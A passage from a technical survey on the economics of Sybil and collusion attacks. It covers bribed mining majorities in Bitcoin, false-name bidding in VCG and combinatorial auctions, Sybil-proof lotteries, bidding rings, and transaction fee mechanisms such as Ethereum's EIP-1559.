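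A majority can also exclude transactions or reverse payments. *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (2024) treats this vulnerability as one of the fundamental questions about Bitcoin's design. A protocol that selects branches only by the work behind them has no way to distinguish an attacking majority from an honest one.

### Pools and rented majorities

All these guarantees depend on coalitions staying below half. Pass and Shi hoped that FruitChains would also help with this, because frequent small rewards give miners less reason to join pools. *On the (De)centralization of FruitChains* (Stouka and Zacharias, 2023) examines the widespread belief that steadier rewards are enough to prevent centralization. Pools would still spare their members from running the full software. In early 2024, Bitcoin's three largest pools together had more than half of the hash rate.

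Someone who rents mining machines for a day has no machines or future rewards to lose if the currency collapses. The traditional argument that a majority owner would not attack depends on the owner facing that loss. An attacker can hire hash rate directly, run a pool that pays more than ordinary mining, or offer rewards to anyone who extends its branch. If miners care only about their immediate income, even a small premium should attract them. The attacker may recover much of the cost from the block rewards on its own branch. Qubic's bonuses to its miners during the Monero campaign show that such payments can attract hash rate.

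A coalition-safe equilibrium does not protect against a bribed majority. Its definition includes mining rewards but not bribes or profits from double-spending, and it measures only the coalition's total gain. A bribed majority may form even if it loses heavily as a group, because each member compares the bribe with its own loss.

### Why small miners can be cheaper to bribe

Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that spreading mining power among many small miners makes a majority cheaper to buy. The economist Eric Budish had estimated the price by assuming that the attacker must compensate miners for everything they would lose if the attack succeeded. Suppose that the attack lasts $T$ blocks, that each block pays $R$, and that a successful attack would wipe out future mining income worth $v$ blocks. Compensating everyone would then cost

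$$(T + v)R.$$

If $v$ is 200,000, a little under four years of Bitcoin blocks, the price at the 2023 block reward is about 1.25 million bitcoin.

Newman points out that a miner needs compensation only for the difference that its own decision makes. If a small miner refuses the bribe and the attack succeeds anyway, it loses its future income just the same. If $f$ is the greatest chance that any one participant's decision will be decisive, the cost falls to

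$$(T + f v)R.$$

Suppose that 100 miners each have 1 per cent of the hash rate, and each would lose future income worth 2,000 block rewards if the attack succeeded. A miner who thinks that joining would raise the chance of success by one percentage point expects to lose only 20 block rewards by joining. Bribing all 100 would then cost about 2,000 block rewards, plus what they would have earned during the attack. A single miner who owned all the hash rate would demand 200,000.

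A miner with half as much power has half as much to lose and is about half as likely to decide whether the attack succeeds, so the compensation it needs for future losses falls to about a quarter. If all miners expect the attack to succeed, no single miner's decision seems to matter, so they need even less compensation, and the expectation could itself make the attack succeed.

Newman also models an attack in which miners can change sides after every block. The attacker offers more when the outcome is uncertain and less when it is nearly settled. If the attacker can commit to these payments, and miners who refuse on principle or are too large to bribe remain clearly below half, the model has only one equilibrium in which miners choose rationally at every stage, and in it every miner open to a bribe joins the attack.

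Newman considers an attacker who reverses about a day of Bitcoin transactions by bribing miners who together hold 60 per cent of the hash rate, none with more than 5 per cent. The expected cost is a little under 12,200 bitcoin, or 310 million dollars in October 2023. In the worst case it could reach 2.35 million bitcoin, because the attacker would have to keep paying high bribes if the race between the two chains stayed close. These figures rest on guesses about who controls the mining machines, because miners keep that secret.

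### Possible defences

Large miners are harder to bribe because they know that their decisions matter. In one of Newman's examples, two miners with 15 per cent of the hash rate each could prevent the attack by acting together. But a large pool does not necessarily behave like a large miner. If its manager controls all of the pool's hash rate but keeps 1 per cent of the profits, the manager has only as much to lose as a miner one hundredth of the pool's size.

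Miners could also promise one another to resist the attack until a certain number of others had joined it. Such promises are hard to enforce, and Newman conjectures that an attacker could overcome any of them by adjusting the bribes.

Victims could rent hash rate themselves to restore the original branch. Moroz and colleagues show that this threat can deter double-spending, since the attacker would gain nothing if the victim reversed the attack. Newman replies that their model leaves out attackers who profit when the currency loses value, for example by betting against it. Such attackers would gain even if the original branch won. The victim would also spend money to recover coins that had lost value.

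Counter-bribes have a similar problem. A victim should be willing to pay up to the value of the threatened payment, and miners about to lose their blocks would also contribute. But recipients of large payments would have to watch for attacks and keep money ready to outbid the attacker. Waiting for more confirmations makes an attack longer and more expensive, although an attacker can avoid extra scrutiny by splitting a large payment into many small ones.

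The community could agree to undo an attack by changing the software, but it would have to act before the attacker cashed out and might have to do so repeatedly. Prosecution could deter people within reach of the courts. Newman thinks organising such an attack in the United States would probably count as market manipulation, but a hostile government or an anonymous group might not care.

Some miners may refuse out of principle or loyalty to the currency. Newman is sceptical, because few miners left F2Pool when the pool manipulated its block timestamps for profit. Relying on such refusals also means giving up the claim that the protocol is safe when everyone is selfish.

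Proof of stake can make joining an attack expensive for each participant. Ethereum confiscates coins from validators who support two conflicting branches, so a small validator can no longer assume that it would lose almost nothing by joining. Newman estimates that the price of a short attack could then return nearly to the level Budish calculated. But the deterrent also depends on what validators expect, because one who is certain that the attack will succeed and make its coins worthless has nothing to lose by joining. Proof-of-work miners have no deposit for the protocol to confiscate.

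## Bidding under false names in auctions

A miner who splits into two keys has to divide its hash rate between them, but a bidder in an auction submits only a claim about what the goods are worth and can repeat it under another name without using any more resources. Even so, bidders gain nothing from extra names in the standard auction for a single item. With several items, no auction can prevent bidders from gaining this way and still always give the goods to the people who value them most.

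In auction theory, false-name-proofness usually means that no bidder can gain by lying about its values, using extra names, or both, whatever the others bid.

### From one item to several

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 dollars to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 7. The bidder pays 7 whether it bids 8 or 80, so it gains nothing by bidding less than 10. Bidding more than 10 changes the result only when a rival has also bid more than 10, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Bidding under a second name doesn't help, because it cannot lower the rival's bid. If the bidder bids 10 under one name and 9 under another, it pays 9 instead of 7.

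The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends this idea to combinatorial auctions, which sell several goods at once and let people bid on any combination. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders:

$$p_i = \text{others' best total without } i \; - \; \text{others' total in the chosen allocation}.$$

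This is the second-price rule when only one item is for sale. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy when there are several items, for anyone who can use only one name.

Suppose one bidder values item A at $6, item B at $5 and both at $11, while a rival values only the pair, at $8. If the first bidder reports truthfully, it wins both items. Without that bidder, the rival would have won the pair, which it values at $8, so the first bidder pays $8 and keeps a surplus of $3.

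Now suppose that it bids 6 on A under one name and 5 on B under another. Without the first bid, the best allocation would give the rival both items, worth 8. With it, the other bidders get 5, the value bid on B under the second name. The bidder therefore pays 8 − 5 = 3 under the first name and, by the same calculation, 8 − 6 = 2 under the second. It wins both items for 5 and keeps a surplus of 6.

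| Bids by the first bidder | Payment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 11 on the pair, under one name | 8 | 3 |
| 6 on A and 5 on B, under two names | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 |
| 8 on A and 8 on B, under two names | 0 + 0 = 0 | 11 |

In the last row, each name's bid would beat the rival on its own, so neither name appears to cause any loss. A bidder who valued the items at 1 dollar each could win them for nothing in the same way, even though the rival values them at 8 dollars.

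*VCG under Sybil (False-Name) Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2020) points out that VCG is vulnerable to false-name bids even with two identical items and bidders who each want only one particular quantity.

### Why no efficient auction is safe

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that changing the payments cannot repair this. No false-name-proof combinatorial auction always gives the goods to the bidders who value them most. Their proof compares a few small auctions, in each of which a rival values only the pair, at 8:

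1. One bidder wants only A and another wants only B, each at 6. Efficiency requires that they win, since 12 is more than 8. The bidder who wants A would still have to win if it valued A at just over 2. It therefore cannot pay more than that, or it would gain by reporting the lower value. The same applies to the bidder who wants B, so together they pay at most a little over 4.
2. A single bidder values each item at 6 and the pair at 12. It could pose as the two bidders in step 1 and pay a little over 4. To discourage this, the auction must charge it no more than that when it uses one name.
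3. A single bidder values each item at 3 and the pair at 6. Efficiency requires that the rival win. But this bidder could claim the values in step 2, win both items for a little over 4 and gain almost 2.

The auctioneer can therefore avoid the problem only by giving up some efficiency or by limiting the kinds of valuation that bidders may report.

### When VCG is safe

The second option works if the goods are not complements. Let $U(S)$ be the highest total value that a set of bidders $S$ can get from the goods, and let $Y$ be the other bidders. Yokoo and colleagues compare a bidder who uses names 1 and 2 with one who wins the same goods under a single name. The two names pay more by

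$$U(Y \cup \{1\}) + U(Y \cup \{2\}) - U(Y) - U(Y \cup \{1,2\}).$$

In the example with values of 6 and 5, the expression equals 8 + 8 − 8 − 11 = −3, so the split saves the bidder 3. The name bidding on B adds nothing to the total when it faces only the rival, but adds 3 when another name is bidding on A. If a new bidder never adds more to a large group than to a smaller group within it, the expression is never negative and VCG is false-name-proof.

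This holds when every bidder's demand satisfies a condition called gross substitutes, which means that if the price of one good rises, the bidder still wants the other goods it was going to buy. The rival in the example violates this condition because it would buy both items at 3 dollars each, but neither if the price of B rose to 6 dollars. An auction of identical units satisfies the condition if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

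*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* corrects an earlier claim that VCG is safe against false-name bids whenever no bidder treats goods as complements. It shows that the other bidders' combined valuation must have decreasing marginal values, as well as each bidder's own. The condition applies to reported values too, so if one participant falsely claims to want all the goods or none, another may gain by splitting its bid across false names.

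### How much efficiency an auction must give up

The simplest false-name-proof auction sells all the goods as one bundle by the second-price rule. Bidders gain nothing by using several names, but someone who wants only some of the goods has to outbid everyone else for the whole bundle. Suppose there are $m$ goods, each worth just under 10 dollars to a different person, and another bidder values the whole set at 10 dollars. That bidder wins everything, and the auction achieves little more than $1/m$ of the possible value. Its worst-case guarantee is $1/m$.

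Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, prove that no false-name-proof auction of a broad kind can guarantee more than

$$\frac{2}{m+1}$$

of the possible value. With two goods that is two thirds, and with nine it is a fifth. The bound covers auctions that don't randomise, treat bidders and goods alike and never charge a bidder more than its reported value. It also assumes that a bidder who is winning everything still does so if the auctioneer adds a good that only this bidder wants. Iwasaki and colleagues consider this last condition mild and know of no false-name-proof auction that violates it, but they hoped to remove it.

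The case of two goods, A and B, shows where the bound comes from. Suppose Ann values the pair at 10 and Bob values A at 9.90. If only A were for sale and Ann valued it at 10, she would have to win. By the last assumption, she also wins when the auctioneer adds B, which Bob doesn't want. Carol then bids 4.90 on B.

If only Bob won after Carol arrived, he could have won by inventing her. If Carol won, she would pay at most 4.90, even if she bid 9.90. With that bid, she and Bob would be in the same position, so he would also pay at most 4.90. Bob, when facing only Ann, could then invent a bidder who offers 9.90 for B, buy both goods for at most 9.80 and gain at least 10 cents. To prevent such false bids, the auction must give Ann the pair, for a value of 10, although Bob and Carol value the goods at 14.80 in total. The example extends to more goods by adding another bidder like Carol for each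 one.

Iwasaki and colleagues also design an auction that reaches the bound when each bidder wants one particular bundle and nothing less. It sets prices from the other bids, so two names cannot buy separate goods for less than the price of the whole set. If the bidder with two names in the VCG example wanted only the pair, each name would pay half of the rival's 8, for the same total as under one name. For bidders with more complicated preferences, they left a gap between the $1/m$ that bundling guarantees and the limit of $2/(m+1)$.

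The gap closes if bidders can also abandon names after the auction. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (Guo and Conitzer, 2012) gives a VCG example in which one bidder offers 4 for items A and B together, another offers 2 for B, and a third values A at 1. The third bidder cannot gain by using several names if it has to pay for everything they win. But it can bid 1 on A under one name and 4 on B under another. Both names win, and the bidder gets A for free and abandons the second name instead of paying for B.

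Under the same conditions as before, Guo and Conitzer prove that no auction that withstands this attack can guarantee more than $1/m$ of the possible value. Selling everything as one bundle is therefore as good as any other method in the worst case. Requiring deposits would discourage withdrawals, but small deposits may not be enough and large ones may keep bidders away.

### A single item leaves no room for lotteries

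The organiser of a concert may prefer to sell tickets by lottery to give fans with less money a chance. A blockchain may choose who adds the next block at random, to keep the richest participant from always winning. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, prove that such a lottery for a single item cannot be both truthful and Sybil-proof. The second-price auction, with ties broken evenly, is the only mechanism that meets all of these conditions:

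- It always gives the item to someone.
- It treats bidders alike.
- Reporting one's true value is a dominant strategy.
- A bidder who values the item at nothing never has to pay.
- A truthful bidder never gains by adding one more name, whatever that name bids.

The simplest lottery picks a winner at random from everyone who offers at least a fixed price, and charges the winner that price. Yokoo and colleagues use this lottery to show that a mechanism that resists manipulation by groups may still be vulnerable to false names. Bidders cannot gain by misreporting together, but a single bidder can improve their chances of winning by bidding under a second name.

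More elaborate prices don't solve the problem. Let $x(z)$ be a bidder's chance of winning if it bids $z$. If truthful bidding is a dominant strategy and worthless bids are free, a bidder with value $v$ gets an average surplus of

$$U(v) = \int_0^v x(z)\,dz.$$

Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 each, and their chances of winning are proportional to their bids. With the prices that make truthful bidding optimal, each wins half the time, pays 1.93 on average and gets an average surplus of 3.07. If one of them also bids 10 under a second name, it wins two thirds of the time and pays an average of 2.89 across both names, so its average surplus rises to 3.78.

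To rule out every lottery, Pan and colleagues first consider a bidder with value 10 facing a crowd who all bid 6. Suppose this bidder wins only 90 per cent of the time, however large the crowd. If it adds a false name that bids 6, that name gets an equal share of the crowd's 10 per cent chance and pays at most 6 when it wins. With $n$ names now in the crowd, the false name earns the bidder at least $4 \times 0.1/n$ on average. For this to be unprofitable, the surplus from the bidder's original bid must fall by at least as much. As the crowd grows one name at a time, these falls add up to at least $0.4 \times (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots)$, which grows without limit, but the surplus cannot fall by more than 10 in total. The bidder's chance of winning must therefore get arbitrarily close to 1 in some large crowds.

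This first step relies on a very large number of bidders. In the example, the required losses exceed 10 only after about a hundred billion names, so the theorem depends on requiring the mechanism to work for any number of bidders.

The rest of the proof concerns two bidders, with values 10 and $v$, where $v$ is lower. The first could add false names bidding $v$ until it was almost sure to win, for a surplus of nearly $10 - v$. To remove the incentive to do this, the mechanism must give it a surplus of at least $10 - v$ when it uses one name. If $v$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, this minimum averages 5. Because one of the two bidders always wins and the mechanism treats them alike, the formula for $U$ also gives an average of exactly 5. The bidder therefore can't get more than the minimum, except at isolated values of $v$, and this minimum is its surplus in the second-price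 auction. Pan and colleagues then extend the result to more bidders by induction.

### Why the mining lottery escapes

Bitcoin also picks winners by lottery, but a miner cannot use the same hash rate under two keys the way a bidder with value 10 can report 10 under two names. The theorem therefore does not apply to the proportional rule if the machines are already in place.

When miners choose how much hash rate to run, the mining contest violates a different condition, truthfulness. Pan and colleagues note that a lottery can satisfy all the other conditions if each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to its bid and every bidder pays a fixed fraction of its bid, win or lose. The mining contest is this lottery with hash rate in place of bids, and miners have no dominant strategy in it. The theorem also covers mechanisms in which participants don't report their values directly, but only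 if those participants have dominant strategies.

The theorem matters for blockchains on which some participants can earn more from a block than others. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms*, a forum post about the result, calls it bad news for those who expect lotteries to decentralise a network more than auctions do. Pan and colleagues observe that a few firms dominate Ethereum's outside market for block contents, even though the protocol chooses proposers at random.

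A lottery can satisfy a weaker condition, that extra names be unprofitable on average when everyone else bids truthfully under one name. Pan and colleagues construct one with a ticket price that rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach the ticket price, the mechanism picks one of those bidders at random and charges the ticket price. Otherwise, it runs a second-price auction.

Suppose ten people have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ticket price is 0.90, and about a quarter of the time at least two of them have values that high. If one bidder adds a false eleventh name, the price rises to about 0.91, and the bidder loses more from the higher price than they gain from the extra chance of winning. Bidders do at least as well on average as in a second-price auction. However, the designer must know how values are distributed, and the proof requires that very high values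 be sufficiently common.

The uniqueness result also fails if there are several identical items and each bidder wants only one. Pan and colleagues describe a mechanism for this case that is Sybil-proof and truthful but sometimes leaves one of the highest bidders without an item.

### Bidders with limited budgets

Bidders often value goods at more than they can afford to pay. The adaptive clinching auction, which Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan introduced in 2008, handles such bidders by raising the price gradually. Whenever the other bidders can no longer afford all of the remaining supply, a bidder clinches (secures) some of it at the current price.

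Suppose 100 units are for sale and two bidders have 100 dollars each. The first values a unit at 2 dollars and the second at 3. Below 1 dollar per unit, either could buy all the units, so neither clinches any. As the price rises from 1 to 2 dollars, each clinches 37.5 units for a total of 50 dollars. The first bidder then drops out, and the second spends its last 50 dollars on the remaining 25 units.

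Researchers already knew that the generalized adaptive clinching auction is truthful if bidders cannot overstate their budgets. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a bidder does at least as well bidding truthfully under one name as using any finite number of names and reporting any values, provided that the names' declared budgets add up to no more than the bidder's true budget. The result holds for a fixed supply that can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts, and for a supply that arrives over time independently of the bids.

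Under the condition on budgets, money plays the role that hash rate plays in mining. An auctioneer can enforce the condition by making bidders deposit the declared budget for each name in advance. In a smart contract, the deposits have to arrive at least one block before the auction settles. Otherwise, a bidder could use a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, to show funds that it doesn't have. Full deposits also prevent a bidder from winning under one of its names and then refusing to pay.

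Zhang and colleagues designed their version for automated market makers, which are smart contracts that trade two assets from a common pool at prices set by a formula. Their mechanism settles orders in batches. It also protects against a trader who adds orders in the opposite direction, even if those orders have unlimited budgets. To get this protection, they accept a weaker form of efficiency, under which some traders could still gain by trading back with the pool afterwards.

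Zhang and colleagues prove that if traders can overstate their budgets, no deterministic mechanism for these markets can be truthful and achieve even the weaker efficiency. This holds even if each trader uses only one name. They also assume that whoever assembles the block includes every order, because earlier work had shown that the protection is impossible if the assembler can leave orders out. The guarantee covers multiple names controlled by one owner, but not separate bidders who coordinate.

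### Exchanges without money

In a combinatorial exchange, participants trade bundles of indivisible goods, sometimes without money. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) studies a design called BRACE, which calculates artificial prices, gives each identity a small random addition to its budget, and assigns each identity a lottery over the bundles it can afford. In a large market, a single identity barely affects prices, so it gains almost nothing by misreporting.

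An owner with many identities can have much more influence. Nag proves that if false identities make up a share $\alpha$ of the market, the change in prices and the owner's benefit from it are each at most a constant times $\alpha$. These bounds cover any attack that changes the mix of reports only slightly. Nag assumes that small changes in the mix cause only small changes in demand, that demand responds steadily to prices, and that only one set of prices balances the market. BRACE's design does not guarantee these properties.

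Protection in large markets depends on each owner's share of the identities. An owner with 10 identities out of 1,000 has 1 per cent of them. If it still has 10 as the market grows to 100,000 identities, its possible gain shrinks towards zero. But if it adds identities to keep its 1 per cent share, it can retain a fixed gain however large the market becomes, as long as it has some profitable way to move prices.

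Nag also argues that BRACE breaks down entirely if one owner's share approaches 100 per cent. The proof assumes that each of that owner's identities keeps receiving at least a fixed amount of some good, which is impossible when the number of identities grows without limit and the supply is limited. The proof therefore shows only that the amount per identity must shrink. A theorem that Nag cites guarantees that BRACE still has an equilibrium for any finite number of identities.

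### Charging for each name

A fee for an extra name restores false-name-proofness if it is larger than the most a bidder could gain by using that name. In the VCG example, the bidder saves $3 with a second name if it divides its true values between the names, but $8 if it overbids on both items. A $4 fee would deter the first split but not the second. The auctioneer would have to set the fee before knowing how much the rival will bid.

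In Nag's model, the necessary fee falls as the market grows. An extra identity can bring its owner a gain from misreporting, roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a gain from moving prices, proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of identities in the market. A fee that covers both gains is enough, so a market four times as large needs a fee about half as high.

A low fee can be worse for honest participants than a high one. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna calculate the equilibrium for their example of a reward split equally among registered names when everyone can buy extra names. If four people share 10 dollars and each name costs 10 cents, each person registers 18 or 19 names, and together they spend about 7.50 dollars on fees. If each name cost just over 1.50 dollars, nobody would gain by buying a second name when the other three had one each. The four would then spend about 6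 dollars on fees and keep about 4 dollars between them, instead of 2.50.

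## Collusion in auctions and in markets for block space

A second-price auction for a single item is Sybil-proof but not collusion-proof. Suppose three bidders value the item at $10, $8 and $3. If they all bid truthfully, the first wins, pays $8 and keeps a surplus of $2, while the second gets nothing. If the second stays out, the first pays only $3 and keeps $7. The pair gains $5 at the seller's expense, and both are better off if the first pays the second any amount between $0 and $5.

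A bidder with several names cannot do this alone, because false names add bids and the pair gains by removing one. Without the side payment, the second bidder would have no reason to stay out, so the auction still satisfies the weak version of group strategyproofness.

### Bidding rings

Economists call such a group a bidding ring. This ring is fairly stable, because the first bidder still bids 10, and the second would have to pay 10 to win. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the first bidder would have to bid just over 3 to collect the gain. The second bidder could then break the agreement, win with a bid of 3.50 and keep 4.50, which is more than the side payment.

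Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, summarise the economic research on bidding rings. McAfee and McMillan worked out a ring's best strategy, with and without side payments, and stressed that members may disagree about which agreement to choose. Che and Kim showed how a seller can protect the revenue-maximising auction for a single item against a ring, but they assume the seller knows the ring's members.

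Anonymity causes problems for the ring too. If the ring above shared its 5 dollars equally among its members, the second bidder could join under two names and collect 3.33 dollars instead of 2.50. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna study second-price auctions in which ring members can use false names, and prove that no ring can be both efficient and Sybil-resistant. They also construct Sybil-resistant rings that work by shrinking the total payout as more names join.

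### From t-truthfulness to posted prices

Goldberg and Hartline proposed a test that allows for side payments, called $t$-truthfulness. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, describe it as the requirement that no coalition of up to $t$ bidders can profit when its members can pay each other. If $v_S$ stands for the true values of a coalition $S$, $b_S$ for any other bids it might make, and $b_{-S}$ for everyone else's bids, the condition is

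$$\sum_{i \in S} u_i(b_S, b_{-S}) \leq \sum_{i \in S} u_i(v_S, b_{-S}) \quad \text{whenever } |S| \leq t.$$

Ordinary truthfulness is the case $t = 1$. The second-price auction passes that test but fails at $t = 2$.

Even $t = 2$ leaves the seller very little freedom. Consider mechanisms that don't randomise and never charge losers. If such a mechanism is truthful, each bidder faces a price that its own bid cannot change, and wins by bidding more than that price. Suppose that Ann values the item highly enough to win in any case, and that her price depends on Bob's bid:

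1. Suppose Bob gets the same result whether he bids 5 or 7, but Ann pays 4 in the first case and 6 in the second. If Bob's true value is 7, he can bid 5, which costs him nothing and saves Ann 2 dollars. Ann's price can therefore change only at the point where Bob himself starts to win.
2. Suppose Bob starts to win at 6, and Ann's price changes by 2 dollars at that point. If Bob's value is 6.10, losing on purpose costs him 10 cents. If it is 5.90, winning on purpose costs him 10 cents. One of these moves saves Ann 2 dollars, and she can compensate him.
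3. Ann's price therefore cannot depend on Bob's bid at all.

The same argument applies to every pair of bidders, so the seller has to offer each one a posted price, which is a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. For goods in unlimited supply, such as downloads of a song, posted prices resist collusion by groups of any size, because one buyer's choice doesn't affect what another is offered.

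Posted prices lose this protection when supply is limited. Suppose the seller offers one item at 6 dollars and picks at random among the bidders who ask for it. The bidders with values 10 and 8 both want it. The bidder with value 3 can ask for it too and agree to pass it on to the bidder with value 10. This raises the pair's chance of getting the item from a half to two thirds, and their average joint surplus from 2 dollars to 2.67. The seller can prevent this by making an offer only to one bidder chosen in advance, but that bidder may not value the item most.

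### Using information about who colludes

Kudva and colleagues get further by giving the seller a classifier, a program that predicts which bidders are colluding. Their mechanism sells several identical items to bidders who each want one. The colluders act as a single participant that can see every bid, make side payments and swap items. The sale works as follows:

1. The classifier labels each bidder as independent or colluding.
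2. The seller uses some of the lower bids from the independent group to set a single price for everyone. The price is never below any bid that influenced it.
3. Independent bidders who bid above the price buy an item each.
4. The seller offers any remaining items to the colluding group at the same price.

If the labels are correct, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for everyone, including the ring. An independent bidder who influences the price cannot also win, and the ring cannot affect the price or the number of items left for the ring. However, the model has only one ring. If two rings shared the second group, each could overbid to crowd out the other.

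Besides the labels, the seller needs to know the distribution of bidders' values to choose the price. A simplified version of the mechanism requires only partial knowledge of the distribution. If the classifier labels everyone as independent, the mechanism becomes the VCG auction and the seller doesn't need to know the distribution.

Kudva and colleagues simulated sales of 10 items to 110 bidders. When 90 per cent of the bidders colluded, VCG's revenue fell to 49 per cent of its level without collusion if values were uniformly distributed, and to 39 per cent if they were exponentially distributed. With perfect labels, the new mechanism kept at least 93 per cent in the uniform case and at least 80 per cent in the exponential case. An ordinary posted price brought in slightly more revenue, but the colluders overbid and took items that independent bidders would otherwise have won.

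Even random labels helped. Kudva and colleagues measured the total value of the items to their buyers, the value that went to independent bidders, and revenue, each as a percentage of its level under VCG without collusion. The table shows the lowest percentage any of the three reached as the proportion of colluders varied.

| Mechanism | Evenly spread values | Exponential values |
|---|---|---|
| New mechanism, labels chosen by coin toss | 80% | 57% |
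| VCG | 49% | 39% |
| Ordinary posted price | 24% | 38% |

Mislabeling an independent bidder as a colluder does more harm than mislabeling a colluder as independent, because the independent bidder then has to compete with the ring for what is left over. The simulations assume that a bidder's likelihood of colluding is unrelated to how much it values the item.

### Auctions run by the block producer

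Blockchains sell the limited space in each block through an auction. Users attach bids to their transactions, and the block producer, a miner or validator, chooses which transactions to include. A transaction fee mechanism specifies which transactions should enter the block, what their senders pay and who receives the money.

Most auction theory assumes that the auctioneer follows the rules. Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, points out that a block producer fully controls the block's contents, can add fake transactions that look like real ones, and can easily make private deals with users. The protocol controls only the payments, which it calculates from the transactions in the block. It can also burn part of a payment, destroying the coins instead of giving them to the producer.

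*Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) explains why most of this research concerns deals between producers and users rather than rings of users. The big producers are well known, while users come and go and have trouble finding each other.

Researchers usually want a mechanism to have three properties:

- It is truthful for users if bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy when the producer follows the rules. Chung and Shi's version also covers users who submit fake bids.
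- It is truthful for the producer if the producer cannot earn more from the current block by adding fake transactions or choosing different ones.
- It is proof against agreements between producers and users.

Roughgarden and Chung and Shi define the third property differently. Roughgarden considers the producer and all the users together. If the block contains the transactions $B$, and the sender of transaction $t$ values its inclusion at $v_t$ and has to burn $q_t$, their joint surplus, leaving out the producer's costs, is

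$$\sum_{t \in B} (v_t - q_t).$$

A mechanism is OCA-proof (OCA stands for off-chain agreement) if users have some way of bidding that always produces the largest possible joint surplus for users and the producer. Payments from users to the producer cancel out in this surplus. Each user must be able to choose a bid without knowing the others' values and must never pay more than the transaction is worth to them, but users need not bid their true values.

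Chung and Shi's version, $c$-side-contract-proofness ($c$-SCP), requires that no coalition of the producer and up to $c$ users can gain by departing from the honest strategy, whatever the other users bid. Roughgarden's definition therefore covers agreements that take money from the protocol, while Chung and Shi's also covers those that take it from other users.

*Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) shows that neither property implies the other when $c$ is 1. If the highest bidders are included for free, the joint surplus is as large as possible, but a user who narrowly missed inclusion can bribe the producer to include them in place of someone else.

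For the opposite case, suppose each user pays 2 dollars if the block confirms up to ten transactions and 1 dollar if it confirms more, and the protocol burns everything. Ten users who each value a place in the block at 2 dollars gain nothing. If they together add a fake eleventh transaction, they spend 11 dollars in total for places worth 20. But no user would pay for the fake alone, because it costs 1 dollar and saves that user only 1 dollar.

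Gafni and Yaish conclude instead that side-contract-proofness is strictly stronger than OCA-proofness. They study blocks that hold one transaction, so an example that needs eleven cannot arise.

### One block under three rules

Suppose a block has room for three transactions, and four users value a place at 10, 8, 3 and 2 dollars.

Bitcoin uses a first-price auction, so each included user pays their bid. Suppose a block has room for three transactions and four users value a place at 10, 8, 3 and 2 dollars. If everyone bids truthfully, the producer includes the top three and collects 21 dollars. But the first user could bid 2.01, still get in and save 7.99, so the auction is not truthful for users. The producer gains nothing by adding fake transactions, because it would only be paying itself. It also cannot gain by making deals with truthful bidders. Replacing the third user with the fourth,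 for example, would give up 3 dollars of revenue to sell a place to someone who values it at 2.

In the second-price version that Chung and colleagues describe, the third slot only sets the price. The transactions worth 10 and 8 go through, and their users each pay the third bid, 3 dollars. This rule is truthful for users, but the producer can put a fake bid of 7.99 in the third slot and raise its revenue from 6 dollars to almost 16. It can also ask the third user to bid 7.99 and share the gain. The joint surplus is 18 dollars in every case, so the rule is OCA-proof but not even 1-SCP. In Roughgarden's version, the third transaction also goes through and all three users pay 3 dollars. A fake bid of 8 then raises the producer's revenue from 9 dollars to 16.

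Ethereum has used a third rule, EIP-1559, since August 2021. The protocol sets a base fee for each block from the sizes of earlier blocks. An empty block lowers the next base fee by 12.5 per cent, and a full one raises it by the same percentage. The protocol burns the base fee, and users can add a tip for the block producer.

If the base fee is 4 dollars, only the first two users want to pay it, and the block has room for both. They gain 6 and 4 dollars, and the protocol burns 8. They need only a negligible tip, and bidding more would not help them. A fake transaction would cost the producer 4 dollars, and including the third user would burn 4 dollars for a place worth only 3 to that user. The rule passes every test because it works like a posted price with enough supply for everyone who accepts it. Roughgarden notes that rings of users also cannot gain in this case.

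If demand has just jumped and the base fee is still 1 dollar, all four users are willing to pay it. They then compete through tips, as in a first-price auction, so truthful bidding is no longer their best strategy. Roughgarden also considers a tipless version, in which everyone pays the same small fixed tip. Truthful bidding is still best for users in this version, but the producer has to choose among the four without regard to their values. If the producer leaves out the first user, the joint surplus is 10 dollars instead of 18, so that user has good reason to buy a place privately.

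| Rule | Truthful for users | Truthful for the producer | OCA-proof | 1-SCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price, third slot sets the price | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Base fee of 4, with tips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base fee of 1, with tips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base fee of 1, tipless | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Chung and colleagues count 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024, or about 2.3 per cent. The rule therefore fails to be truthful for users in a small minority of blocks, but these tend to come at times of high demand.

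Burning is essential to the base fee. If the producer received the 4 dollars instead, the third user could pay the fee publicly and get 2 dollars back privately. The user would gain 1 dollar and the producer 2, so the base fee would no longer keep out users who value a place at less than 4. Roughgarden suggests that, instead of burning the fee, the protocol could give it to the producers of later blocks. By contrast, burning part of the bids in a first-price auction would encourage users to bid almost nothing publicly and pay the producer directly.

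### Limited space and a single colluding user

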